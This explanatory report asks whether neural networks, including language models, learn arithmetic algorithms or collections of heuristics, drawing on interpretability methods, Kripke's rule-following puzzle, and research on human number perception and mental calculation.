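# Do neural networks learn general algorithms or collections of heuristics? Evidence from human and machine arithmetic

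## What would it mean for a network to have learned an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Its designers choose a general layout and run the network on many examples. After each batch of examples, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained this way to predict the next piece of a text, and most of them learn to add in the process. Given "47 + 38 =", they continue with "85", although nobody programmed an addition routine into them.

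It is less clear what the training left in the weights. It could be a general procedure like the one children learn at school, a very large store of memorized sums, or a collection of partial rules that together give the right answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, often use arithmetic to investigate this question because a system could do arithmetic in any of these ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that several language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules whose combined effects produce an answer.

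### The argument from human number sense

The way people handle numbers is one reason to expect partial rules. A person can see at a glance that there are three coins on a table but can only estimate the number in a jar of sixty, and the error grows with the number of coins. Most adults recall 7 × 8 from memory but need pencil and paper, or some time, to work out 347 + 286. Infants and many animals can judge quantities without language or counting, while people learn multiplication tables and written addition at school. Even the perception of quantity may involve two mechanisms. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023), recordings from the brain point to one that estimates quantities and another that sharpens the estimate for small numbers only, though the finding does not settle a long debate.

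So human skill with numbers seems to be assembled from parts. Training a network, like evolution and schooling, keeps whatever works, and may also produce skills built this way.

This analogy needs testing. A language model learns arithmetic through a single training process applied mostly to text, without separate stages of evolution and school. Also, one of the parts that people assemble is written addition, which is a completely general procedure, so even if the analogy holds fully, a network could still have an algorithm among its parts.

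### Three machines that add

In this report, an *algorithm* is a finite procedure that gives the correct answer for every input of a task, including inputs of any size. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely for any definite procedure, whether or not its answers are correct. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A *lookup table* is a set of stored answers to individual problems, with no computation that carries over to new ones.

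Consider three machines that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

The table machine stores all 100 × 100 = 10,000 answers. For 47 + 38, it goes to row 47, column 38, and returns the 85 stored there.

The column machine adds the way children do on paper. It starts at the right with 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then moves left to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. In a column with digits a and b and incoming carry c, the machine writes the last digit of a + b + c and carries 1 if the sum is 10 or more. It repeats this until the digits run out.

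The estimating machine has two paths. A rough path places 47 + 38 somewhere in the eighties, and an exact path uses only the last digits, 7 and 8, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Each path alone is a heuristic. Of the 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198, the rough path leaves ten and the exact path leaves twenty, but only 85 is consistent with both.

The estimating machine is based on a real language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway represents a sum near 92, another represents a sum ending in 5, and the two combine to give 95.

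All three machines score 100 per cent on the 10,000 problems, so telling them apart by their answers requires larger numbers. Suppose the estimating machine's rough path is never off by more than 2 per cent, and the machine returns the number nearest to its estimate that has the right last digit. Its answer is correct whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. For sums up to 198, the error stays below 4, so the machine is always right, and it stays reliable for sums up to nearly 250. For 4,712 + 3,856, the estimate can be off by as much as 171, so the machine may return any of 35 numbers that end in 8.

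| Machine | What it stores | 47 + 38 | 4,712 + 3,856 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10,000 answers | 85 | no entry |
| Column | 100 single-digit sums and a carrying rule | 85 | 8,568 |
| Estimating | a rough estimator and 100 last-digit facts | 85 | a number near 8,568 that ends in 8 |

Errors also help tell the machines apart. A wrong answer of 8,528, with the right size and last digit, would suggest the estimating machine much more than a column machine that had dropped a carry.

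The column machine contains a small lookup table of its own, the single-digit sums. It is still an algorithm because it reuses the same hundred facts at every column, while a table for all numbers below 10,000 would need a hundred million entries. The estimating machine can also be made into an algorithm. Suppose its rough path rounds each number to the nearest multiple of five and adds the rounded numbers exactly. Rounding then changes each number by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4, so the last digit always identifies the right answer, for numbers of any length. This version needs another algorithm inside it to add the rounded numbers. A network that combines a rough path with an exact one could therefore be an algorithm or a heuristic device, depending on whether the rough path stays accurate enough as the numbers grow.

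### Quus

The obvious remedy is to test networks on larger numbers, as many researchers have done. Such tests can expose a table or a poor estimator, but they cannot prove that a network has learned an algorithm, because any finite set of answers is consistent with more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now meets 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant another function, "quus":

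x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5.

Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke's sceptic admits that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about the person ought to make it false, and Kripke considers the candidates and finds none that works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists them. One is a general instruction held in the mind, which the sceptic can reinterpret just as he reinterpreted "plus". Another is the person's disposition to give sums as answers. The sceptic responds by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition about, and differs from it for larger numbers.

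Suppose a machine adds correctly when both numbers are below 100 and returns 5 otherwise. It passes all 10,000 tests on numbers below 100. So do machines that switch to 5 at 101, at 102, and so on without end. A new test with four-digit numbers eliminates some of these rivals and leaves infinitely many others. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a study of how functions on short lists extend to longer ones, opens with the same puzzle. It draws from Kripke the lesson that any function that fits the examples is a possible extension of them, and looks to symmetries to narrow the choice. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the point to language models. They argue that accuracy on problems held back from training, or on harder problems of a new kind, only adds another finite set of cases.

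Nobody expects a trained network to start answering 5, as quus does, but someone might really build the estimating machine, a quus-like device that agrees with addition on every small sum and goes wrong on large ones. A trained network could behave the same way, and a test that used only small sums would miss it.

Kripke himself is asking about meaning, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes from any doubt about arithmetic or memory. The sceptic grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and asks what makes it true that the person was ever adding. A network's users can settle which answer counts as correct, because they want sums. Kripke's solution similarly appeals to a community whose members correct one another. As Barman and colleagues observe, such a shared practice fixes the right answer without revealing what capacity produces it. Which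 function the network computes, and how, is still an empirical question.

### Why look inside, and why that may not be enough

Two different algorithms can give the same output for every input. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, describes a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two (2x + 2), or add one and then double (2(x + 1)). These procedures agree on every number, so no test of the outputs could show which one the network uses. Inspecting the network's internals might, if it revealed a part whose value is 2x or one whose value is x + 1.

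Inspecting a machine also helps predict how it will handle numbers that nobody has tested. Finding that the column machine applies one carrying step in the same way at every column would be a good reason to trust it on longer sums, while finding 10,000 separate entries would be a good reason not to. Neither discovery would refute Kripke's sceptic, but either would be a much better basis for prediction than a list of correct answers.

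Asking a model how it did a sum is easy but unreliable. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why such an account can be wrong. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it learned to do arithmetic "in its head" by whatever method emerged in training. The steps a model writes out while solving a problem can also mislead. Barman and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked it to write out every step. On five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right but applied the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90.

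There are also reasons to doubt that inspecting a network will settle the matter. Kripke considered the reply that a person or device adds because it contains a machine that embodies addition. He objected that real machines are finite and break down, and that an observer can call an output a malfunction only after deciding which function the machine is supposed to compute. Most people would call a pocket calculator that fails on twelve-digit numbers an adding machine that has run out of room, but its parts are equally consistent with a machine that perfectly computes a truncated version of addition. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, answers that the standard account of physical computation avoids this objection without circular reasoning. The same difficulty arises in practice when a network fails on a long sum, because it may be an adder short of capacity or it may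 never have been an adder. The weights don't specify which function the network is supposed to compute, so an answer has to rest on how the failure comes about.

Morrison has a more practical worry. For the great majority of networks, nobody has found components that correspond to the steps of an algorithm, and perhaps there are none. He proposes to identify a network's algorithm by how quickly it learns related functions. A network that computes 2(x + 1) has to change one number to reach 4(x + 1), which is 4x + 4, and two numbers to reach 4x + 2. For a network that computes 2x + 2, these counts are reversed. A network that has memorised four answers must change all four in either case. Morrison trained two small networks on the outputs of 2x + 2, then retrained them on further functions, and found that one was quicker at the 4x + 4 family and the other at the 4x + 2 family. The idea is ingenious,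 but the demonstration covers only two toy networks. Morrison also accepts that, on his account, a network's algorithm depends partly on its learning rule, which is awkward to apply to a finished model whose weights no longer change.

### The parts of a language model

Most work on arithmetic in language models therefore still looks for parts, and following it takes some vocabulary.

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of *tokens*. A token is an item from a fixed list of words, word fragments and other strings, which often includes short numbers as single items. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, every number from 0 to 1,000 is one token, so the model receives "226" as a single item rather than as a 2, a 2 and a 6. The token itself doesn't indicate that the number ends in 6, so the model has to learn this from how the number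 is used in text. Nor does the input separate the digits into the columns used in column addition. The model also produces any answer of up to three digits as a single token.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers* (Llama-3-8B has 32). In each layer, *attention* first moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, for instance from "226" to the "=" sign, where the model must give its answer. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), made up of thousands of *neurons*, then works on each position separately. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by the strength of its response. If h₁, h₂, … are the response strengths and v₁, v₂, … the fixed vectors, the MLP's output is h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, so that many weak contributions can add up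 to a decisive one.

After the last layer, the model computes a *logit* for every token on its list, a score that rises with the probability of that token coming next. A single run from input to logits is a *forward pass*. The fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps the model can perform in one pass, but adding numbers one column at a time takes another step for every extra digit. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, and reading them back in later passes.

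### Testing a claimed mechanism

A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. Researchers have a few tools for finding circuits and learning what they do, and these tools differ in how much they can show.

A *probe* is a small separate model trained to read a quantity, such as the last digit of the coming answer, from the network's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that state, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in producing the output.

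*Ablation* tests whether a network uses a particular component. The researcher switches the component off, or replaces its output with its average over many inputs, and measures what the network can no longer do. If the network loses an ability, the component matters for that ability, but the test doesn't show what the component contributes.

*Activation patching* is more specific because it replaces the component's state with its state from another input. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ran "226 − 68 =" with one component's state taken from "21 + 17 =" and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. A large shift marks the component as part of the circuit.

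An *interchange intervention* uses the same kind of swap to test a specific hypothesis about the algorithm. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, a diagram of variables in which each one determines the next. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that a particular location in the network holds S. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and then on (4, 5, 6), where S would be 9. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the state of the location thought to hold S with its state from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem.

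An output of 12 is weak evidence on its own, because with these inputs a location that held x + z would also give 12 (4 + 6 + 2), and so would one that held y + z. If we replace (4, 5, 6) with (4, 6, 9), the hypotheses that the location holds x + y, x + z or y + z predict 13, 15 and 16 respectively. The full test therefore requires agreement for every pair of inputs. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. If the network and the causal model agree on all of them, and a matching test succeeds for the location that holds z, then the network implements that algorithm on that range in a precise sense.

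Trained networks seldom pass so cleanly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to the fourth layer, the results of swaps were consistent with the three numbers still being separate. By the eleventh, only the complete sum was left. Between those layers, the researchers looked for a stage at which the network had added two of the numbers but not yet the third. The hypothesis that it begins with x + y did better than the hypotheses that it begins with either other pair, which makes sense in a model where information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but it held for only some of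 the swaps. The researchers infer that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

The hypothesis that the network's state determines x + y + z passed perfectly at every layer. It has no intermediate steps to get wrong, so its success doesn't show whether the network adds column by column or looks up answers in a table. Hypotheses with intermediate steps explain more but fit less well. There are also always more of them to try because, as Pîslar and colleagues note, infinitely many algorithms solve any task if useless extra steps are allowed.

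## Do people perceive quantity with one system or several?

Researchers who study how people perceive quantity face much the same problem as those who study networks, because more than one mechanism could produce the answers they observe. The oldest data come from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who published an experiment on himself in 1871. He threw black beans towards a small box 1,027 times, and each time guessed at a glance how many had landed in it. He was always right about three or four beans but made mistakes from five upwards. *Making Sense of Number, Bit-by-Bit* (Cheyette, 2021) gives the rule Jevons fitted to his errors, in which the average error is zero up to 4.5 beans and 0.12 × (n − 4.5) for any larger number n, or about 1.3 beans for a throw of 15. Psychologists still disagree about whether a different mechanism takes over between four and five.

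### Exact small sets and rough large ones

Psychologists call the fast, near-perfect recognition of small sets *subitizing*, a word that Kaufman and colleagues coined in 1949 from the Latin for "sudden". It works for up to about four objects, and each additional object in that range adds about 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time. For larger sets, people have to count to get an exact answer, which takes 250 to 350 milliseconds per additional object. If the objects disappear too soon to count, people can only estimate.

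Most researchers attribute these estimates to an *approximate number system*, whose error grows in proportion to the size of the set. In the standard model, a person's internal estimate of n objects varies from one look to the next. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w is the person's *Weber fraction*. If w is 0.15, the standard deviation is 1.5 for 10 objects and 15 for 100.

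To say which of two sets is larger, the person compares two such estimates. Their difference is n₁ − n₂ on average, and its standard deviation is w√(n₁² + n₂²), because the variances of independent errors add. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

P(correct) = Φ(|n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 0.5, the success rate of guessing. For w = 0.15, the formula gives these results:

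| Sets | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 2 | 2.34 | 80% |
| 100 and 120 | 20 | 23.4 | 80% |
| 100 and 101 | 1 | 21.3 | 52% |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 91% |
| 30 and 40 | 10 | 7.5 | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 99.9% |

Making both sets ten times larger multiplies the difference and its standard deviation by ten, so the chance of a correct answer stays the same. How easily people can tell two quantities apart therefore depends on their ratio, a relationship known as *Weber's law*.

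A person's measured Weber fraction, however, depends partly on how long they can look and where. Cheyette describes an experiment in which 27 adults estimated the number of dots in displays of 10 to 90 while a camera tracked their eyes. When the dots stayed on the screen for longer, people's estimates rose towards the true number and varied less, largely because they had time to look directly at more of the dots. A dot viewed directly added about twice as much to the estimate as one in the periphery.

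### Evidence for two systems

As the last row of the table shows, people might seem exact with small sets only because small numbers differ by large ratios. One object and any larger set differ by a ratio of at least 2 to 1. Revkin and colleagues tested this explanation in 2008, in an experiment that Cheyette considers decisive. People saw 1 to 8 dots in one condition and 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 in the other, so the ratios between the numbers were the same. In both conditions, they knew the possible numbers in advance and answered with the same eight keys. Under Weber's law alone, telling 3 from 4 would be exactly as hard as telling 30 from 40, but people were almost perfect from 1 to 4 and far from perfect from 10 to 40.

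The most common explanation is that people have a second system that tracks individual objects. It assigns one mental marker to each object and has only about four markers, so it represents small sets exactly but can't represent larger ones. The approximate number system estimates the size of larger sets.

*Crossing the Boundary* (2025), a study of infants' memory for sequences, summarizes experiments in which babies of 10 to 12 months watched an adult put crackers into two containers. The babies crawled to the fuller container when the choice was between one cracker and two, or one and three, but chose at random between one and four. Weber's law predicts that one and four should be the easiest pair to tell apart, because their ratio is the largest. A system that can track only three objects could explain the failure, but proponents of the two-system view would then have to explain why the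 approximate number system doesn't help the babies with such an easy comparison.

The most direct evidence comes from the brain recordings mentioned earlier, which Esther Kutter, Florian Mormann, Andreas Nieder and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. The 17 participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the temporal lobe to help surgeons find the source of their seizures. They saw between one and nine dots for half a second and said whether the number was odd or even. According to the University of Bonn, they made almost no mistakes with up to four dots, but above four, errors and response times increased with the number of dots.

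The researchers recorded 801 neurons, some of which had a preferred number. A neuron whose preferred number is seven fires most for seven dots, less for six or eight, and less again for five or nine. Quanta Magazine reports that as the preferred number rose above four, neurons responded to a wider range of neighboring numbers. Neurons for one to four responded more selectively, all with the same small error. The researchers attribute this precision to inhibition: when a neuron for three fires, it suppresses those for two and four. Nieder had previously believed in a single mechanism, and the team had designed the experiment to study odd and even numbers, not to look for a boundary between small and large ones.

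These neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. In monkeys, most number neurons are in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, which the electrodes did not reach. The neurologist Pedro Pinheiro-Chagas suggested to Quanta Magazine that the recorded cells may respond to concepts, such as the idea of "three", as a famous neuron in the same region responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. If so, their sharp boundary could result from subitizing that had already happened elsewhere.

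Other brain recordings give mixed evidence. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (2021) used brain scans to locate groups of cells that respond most to particular numbers. Six regions contained such groups when people viewed 1 to 7 objects, and a similar network appeared when they viewed 1 to 64. This fits a single system, although two mechanisms could occupy the same regions. Fornaciai and Park (2017), in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, instead interpret their recordings of electrical activity from the scalp as evidence for several mechanisms. They also point to three patterns in behaviour, which would imply three mechanisms if every change of pattern meant a new one. The smallest difference that people can detect is constant for very small sets, grows in proportion to the number of objects for larger sets, and grows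 only with the square root of that number when the objects are so dense that they begin to look like a texture.

### One estimator with limited information

Cheyette and Steven Piantadosi argue that a single estimator would show a break near four if it could process only a limited amount of information. Their premise is that people and animals encounter small sets much more often than large ones. The frequencies of number words, and of the group sizes that wild baboons encounter, fall roughly as 1/n².

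In information theory, identifying a rare event takes more information than identifying a common one. An event with probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If the probability of encountering n objects is proportional to 1/n², identifying n exactly takes about 0.7 + 2 log₂ n bits. One object takes 0.7 bits, two take 2.7, three take 3.9, four take 4.7 and eight take 6.7. An observer limited to 4.1 bits can identify three exactly and get four right about nine times in ten, but can only narrow eight down to a range of likely numbers.

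To make this precise, let P(n) be the probability of meeting n objects, Q(k) the probability that the observer assigns to k objects before looking, and Q(k | n) the probability of answering k after seeing n. Cheyette and Piantadosi look for the answers with the smallest average squared error, subject to the limit

Σₖ Q(k | n) log₂(Q(k | n) / Q(k)) ≤ min(B, R·t), for every n.

The left side measures, in bits, how far the display has moved the observer from those prior expectations. The right side is the budget, which grows at a rate of R bits per second over the viewing time t until it reaches a maximum, B. The solution is

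Q(k | n) ∝ Q(k) · exp(−P(n)(n − k)² / λₙ),

where λₙ is a number that keeps the observer within the budget. The answers are thus a compromise between prior expectations and a bell curve centred on the true number. If the budget is large enough to identify n, the curve shrinks to a single value. For larger sets it widens, roughly in proportion to n, because P(n) becomes smaller. The observer's expectation of small numbers also pulls the answers down, which would explain why people tend to underestimate large sets. The number four appears nowhere in the equations. The break occurs wherever the budget runs out.

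The range of exact perception should therefore shrink gradually when people have less time to look, and their estimates of large sets should get worse at the same time. Neither effect follows from a tracker with four fixed slots. In three online experiments with 100 participants each, people saw 1 to 15 dots for 40 to 640 milliseconds. A fourth experiment varied the contrast of the dots instead. People made almost no errors with small sets at the longest viewing times, but at the shortest they made errors even with small sets, and these grew in proportion to the number of dots. The researchers calculated that most people stop gaining information after 100 to 150 milliseconds, when they have gained just over four bits in total.

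The model fitted these data much better than Weber's law did, even when the Weber fraction could change with viewing time. But neither version of Weber's law included an exact system for small sets. The comparison therefore shows that Weber's law alone is inadequate, as Revkin's experiment had already shown, but it doesn't test the two-system view.

### Testing the accounts against each other

Heng, Woodford and Polania (2025), in *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time*, reanalysed the same data with a different single estimator. In their reading of Cheyette and Piantadosi's model, the observer perceives the number n without noise, and errors arise because the model penalises answers far from the usual ones. In their own model, the observer perceives the logarithm of n with a random error that shrinks as viewing time increases, then combines the result with prior expectations.

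The noisy-perception model fitted better overall in all four experiments. It also kept the standard deviation of its estimates in proportion to their average, as happens with people's estimates above four, whereas Cheyette and Piantadosi's model did not. But Cheyette and Piantadosi's model did better for sets of three, four and five, and for all sets up to five when the researchers let both models adjust their prior expectations. Heng and colleagues say that their noisy-perception model doesn't predict subitizing in principle. Its answers for small sets look exact only because rounding to a whole number removes the small errors. The noisy-perception model is therefore the weaker of the two in the range where subitizing occurs, which leaves room for a separate mechanism there.

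Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*. Sixteen adults judged whether there were more red or green dots. When one colour appeared after the other, they made almost no errors with sets of 1 to 4, whatever the ratio, while their performance on sets of 6 to 32 followed Weber's law. When both colours appeared together, performance on the small sets also followed Weber's law, and they got about a fifth of the hardest comparisons wrong. The researchers conclude that subitizing cannot handle two sets at once, and that the approximate number system takes over when it fails.

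A single estimator could also explain part of this result. If two sets share a fixed amount of information, each gets fewer bits, and even estimates of small sets become approximate. But estimates of large sets should also get worse, and Liu and colleagues found that people were about equally efficient with large sets in both tasks. This favours two systems but isn't conclusive, because people in the sequential task had to remember the first set for a second and a half, which might have impaired their performance as much as dividing their attention did in the other task.

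Liu and colleagues also compared how efficient each person was with small and with large sets. The two scores were strongly correlated when the colours appeared together (r = 0.76) but not significantly correlated when they appeared in sequence (r = 0.36). They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms. With 16 people, though, a correlation of 0.36 is far from showing that the two skills are unrelated, and it is inconclusive by the researchers' own statistical criterion.

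*Groupitizing* (2025) reports no consensus on whether the two processes are neatly separate. When a second task takes up their attention, people are only as precise with small sets as they usually are with large ones. Arranging objects in groups extends the range in which people are precise. The effect of grouping is consistent with either account, since people might subitize each group and combine the results, or an orderly arrangement might take less information to represent.

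### Number, area or density?

A display with more dots usually also has a larger dotted area or a higher density. Some researchers argue that people perceive these simpler features and infer the number from them. Others propose a general magnitude system that combines number, area and density on one scale. In support, several studies have found that area and density bias people's estimates of number.

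Cheyette replies that we should expect such biases from a visual system adapted to scenes in which these features nearly always vary together. He also cites evidence that people can judge number, area and density separately without training, and that they judge number most precisely. Looking at a set of many items for a while also makes the next set seem to have fewer, even when experimenters control for the other features.

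Liu and colleagues' control experiment suggests that area has some influence on people's judgements, but much less than number. They shrank the green or red circles in their displays to 56 per cent of their original area but left the squares unchanged, so that four circles covered less area than three squares. In the hardest comparisons, a person who relied entirely on area would have been wrong half the time. When both sets appeared together, people were wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with about a fifth in the main experiment.

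Recent studies examine what people treat as a single object when they estimate number. Joining dots with lines lowers people's estimates. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* (2026) finds that this effect does not come from attention to the connected dots, and concludes that the approximate number system treats connected dots as single units. *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation* (Guan, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates are also affected when separate pieces could fit together into a larger object, as in a jigsaw puzzle. These results suggest that the visual system divides a scene into objects before estimating their number, and are hard to explain if people simply measure area or density.

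Cheyette extends this idea in a second model that has no number system. It uses a limited number of bits to store the positions of objects on a 7 × 7 grid, then adds up the stored objects to get their number. It too is exact for small sets and approximate for large ones. On this account, the limits of number perception are limits of spatial memory. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* (2024) considers the opposite possibility, that the two abilities are separate even though both involve the same part of the parietal cortex.

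### From rough quantities to exact integers

In *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, Carey and Barner (2019) argue that the approximate number system, whatever it represents, is a poor starting point for whole numbers. They argue against the popular view that children learn what number words mean by attaching them to approximate quantities.

Their main evidence is the order in which children learn what number words mean. Soon after the age of two, middle-class American children can recite the numbers up to about ten, but they don't know what the words mean. When asked for a number of toys, they first learn to respond correctly to "one", months later to "two", then to "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half to four, they work out how to use counting to produce any number on their list. Until then, most answer at random when asked to estimate sets of more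 than four. If children were attaching words to approximate quantities, they should have a rough idea of what "seven" means.

Carey and colleagues took 60 children who had recently learned to count out sets and taught them to pick the picture with ten animals from a pair, for example ten against twenty. All the children learned their training pair. With pictures of new animals in the same numbers, they chose correctly 52 per cent of the time for ten against twenty and 50 per cent for ten against thirty, no better than guessing. Children of that age can easily see the difference between such sets, but these children had not connected it with the word "ten".

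Carey and Barner also argue that the approximate number system could never supply exact numbers. One definition of the whole numbers says that every number has a successor, which is that number plus one. But an approximate quantity is more like a length, and there is no next length after a given one. Another definition uses one-to-one correspondence, where two sets are equal in number if each member of one pairs with exactly one member of the other. This pairing is between individual objects, and an overall magnitude doesn't represent individual objects. Counting provides both successors and one-to-one correspondence, since each number word goes with one object and the next word means one more. On this view, exact arithmetic, with its memorized facts and taught procedures, depends on counting.

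The history of number words fits this argument. No known language has a system of words for large approximate quantities, but in many tally systems people match objects one by one with fingers and other body parts. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand".

There is some evidence for a closer link between approximate and exact number. In 2008, Halberda and colleagues found that people who were better at telling sets of dots apart had also done better in mathematics at school. But Cheyette's review of later work found that this correlation largely disappears in studies that control for other abilities, and that training people to estimate has had mixed results in improving their arithmetic. Carey and Barner accept that adults connect number words with approximate quantities, but deny that the words get their meaning that way. The two kinds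 of number may also be separate in the brain. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (2018) found one group of neurons that responded to numbers of dots and another that responded to written numerals, but none that responded to both.

### What a break in behaviour can prove

Kaufman and colleagues separated subitizing from estimating in 1949 because people's speed, accuracy and confidence changed discontinuously. Many later researchers have reasoned the same way. Cheyette calls inferring different mechanisms from different performance an inductive leap. A single mechanism can also produce abrupt changes. An animal switches gaits as it speeds up while using the same legs, and a neuron stays silent until its input crosses a threshold. In the limited-information estimator, a single equation produces both exact and approximate answers. Piantadosi told Quanta Magazine that Kutter's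 recordings show real differences between small and large numbers in the brain, but that one process can produce both patterns.

Smooth behaviour doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism, either. *Kicking the mental number line* (2026) lists several studies that found no clear boundary between subitizing and estimation, and suggests that the boundary may depend on the task. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* (2008) describes one such task, in which adults tapped a given number of times without counting. Their errors followed Weber's law for both small and large numbers. They may have only one system, or they may have two and use only the approximate one for tapping.

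Disrupting one ability and checking whether the other still works is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this by dividing people's attention, and ablation does it in a network. Even then, both abilities may depend on the same mechanism, with one needing more of it than the other.

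## How do people calculate exactly?

Adults calculate exactly by combining memorized facts, mental shortcuts and written procedures, depending on the numbers. The problems 6 + 7, 48 + 37 and 4,836 × 57 illustrate most of these methods.

### From memory to paper

Some adults remember that 6 + 7 is 13, which psychologists call *retrieval*. Others use *decomposition*, for example by splitting the 7 to pass through ten (6 + 4 + 3). Others count up from the larger number. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, timed 90 students in Geneva on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and a week later asked how they solved each one. For sums above ten, apart from doubles such as 7 + 7, the students reported retrieval 24 per cent of the time. They decomposed most of the others and counted for about 15 per cent. They took an average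 of 1.6 seconds to solve 6 + 7, nearly twice as long as 6 + 6.

Hardly anyone has memorized 48 + 37. People can add the tens and units separately (70 + 15), or round 48 up to 50, add 37 and take away 2. Both methods take advantage of round numbers. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, people adding lists of numbers were faster at steps that landed on a round number than at steps that fell short of one or went past it. They were fastest at steps that started from one. The size of the numbers can't explain why landing on a round number was faster than falling short, because a step that falls short usually adds less.

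Carrying and borrowing slow people down. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, which compared children with younger and older adults, found that problems with a carry or a borrow took 1.8 seconds longer on average than problems without one. Part of the difficulty is remembering intermediate results. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, people calculated more slowly when a second task occupied their visual memory, and harder second tasks slowed them more.

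For 4,836 × 57, rounding gives a quick estimate: 5,000 × 57 is 285,000, about 3 per cent too high. Correcting it means subtracting 164 × 57, which is another hard multiplication. Most people would reach for paper and multiply 4,836 by 7 first:

| Calculation | Result | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 × 7 + 4 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 × 7 + 2 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 × 7 + 5 | 33 | 33 | |

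This gives 33,852. Repeating the steps with the 5 and shifting the result one place to the left gives 241,800. Column addition of the two results gives the answer, 275,652. As in column addition, longer numbers need more steps but no harder ones, and people write the intermediate results on paper.

### Speed, errors and mixed strategies

Even with single digits, people are slower and less accurate when the numbers are larger. Psychologists call this the *problem-size effect*. The Geneva students made errors on 0.7 per cent of sums up to ten and 4.8 per cent of larger ones. Their average time, excluding doubles, was 0.92 seconds for the small sums and 1.45 seconds for the large.

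*Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* summarizes the classic measurements, which Groen and Parkman made in 1972. First graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, as they would if they counted up from the larger number, solving 2 + 4 as "four, five, six". Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer per unit. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting and concluded that adults retrieve the answer from memory. But retrieval alone shouldn't take longer for larger numbers, so they suggested that adults fall back on counting in about 5 per cent of trials, which would explain the 20 milliseconds because 5 per cent of 410 is about 20.

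Memorized answers might also come more slowly for large numbers because children practise large problems less, or because the answers compete with one another. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* gives the example of 8 × 6, which may bring to mind 56 as well as 48. Human memory for arithmetic is a kind of lookup table in which some entries are much easier to find than others.

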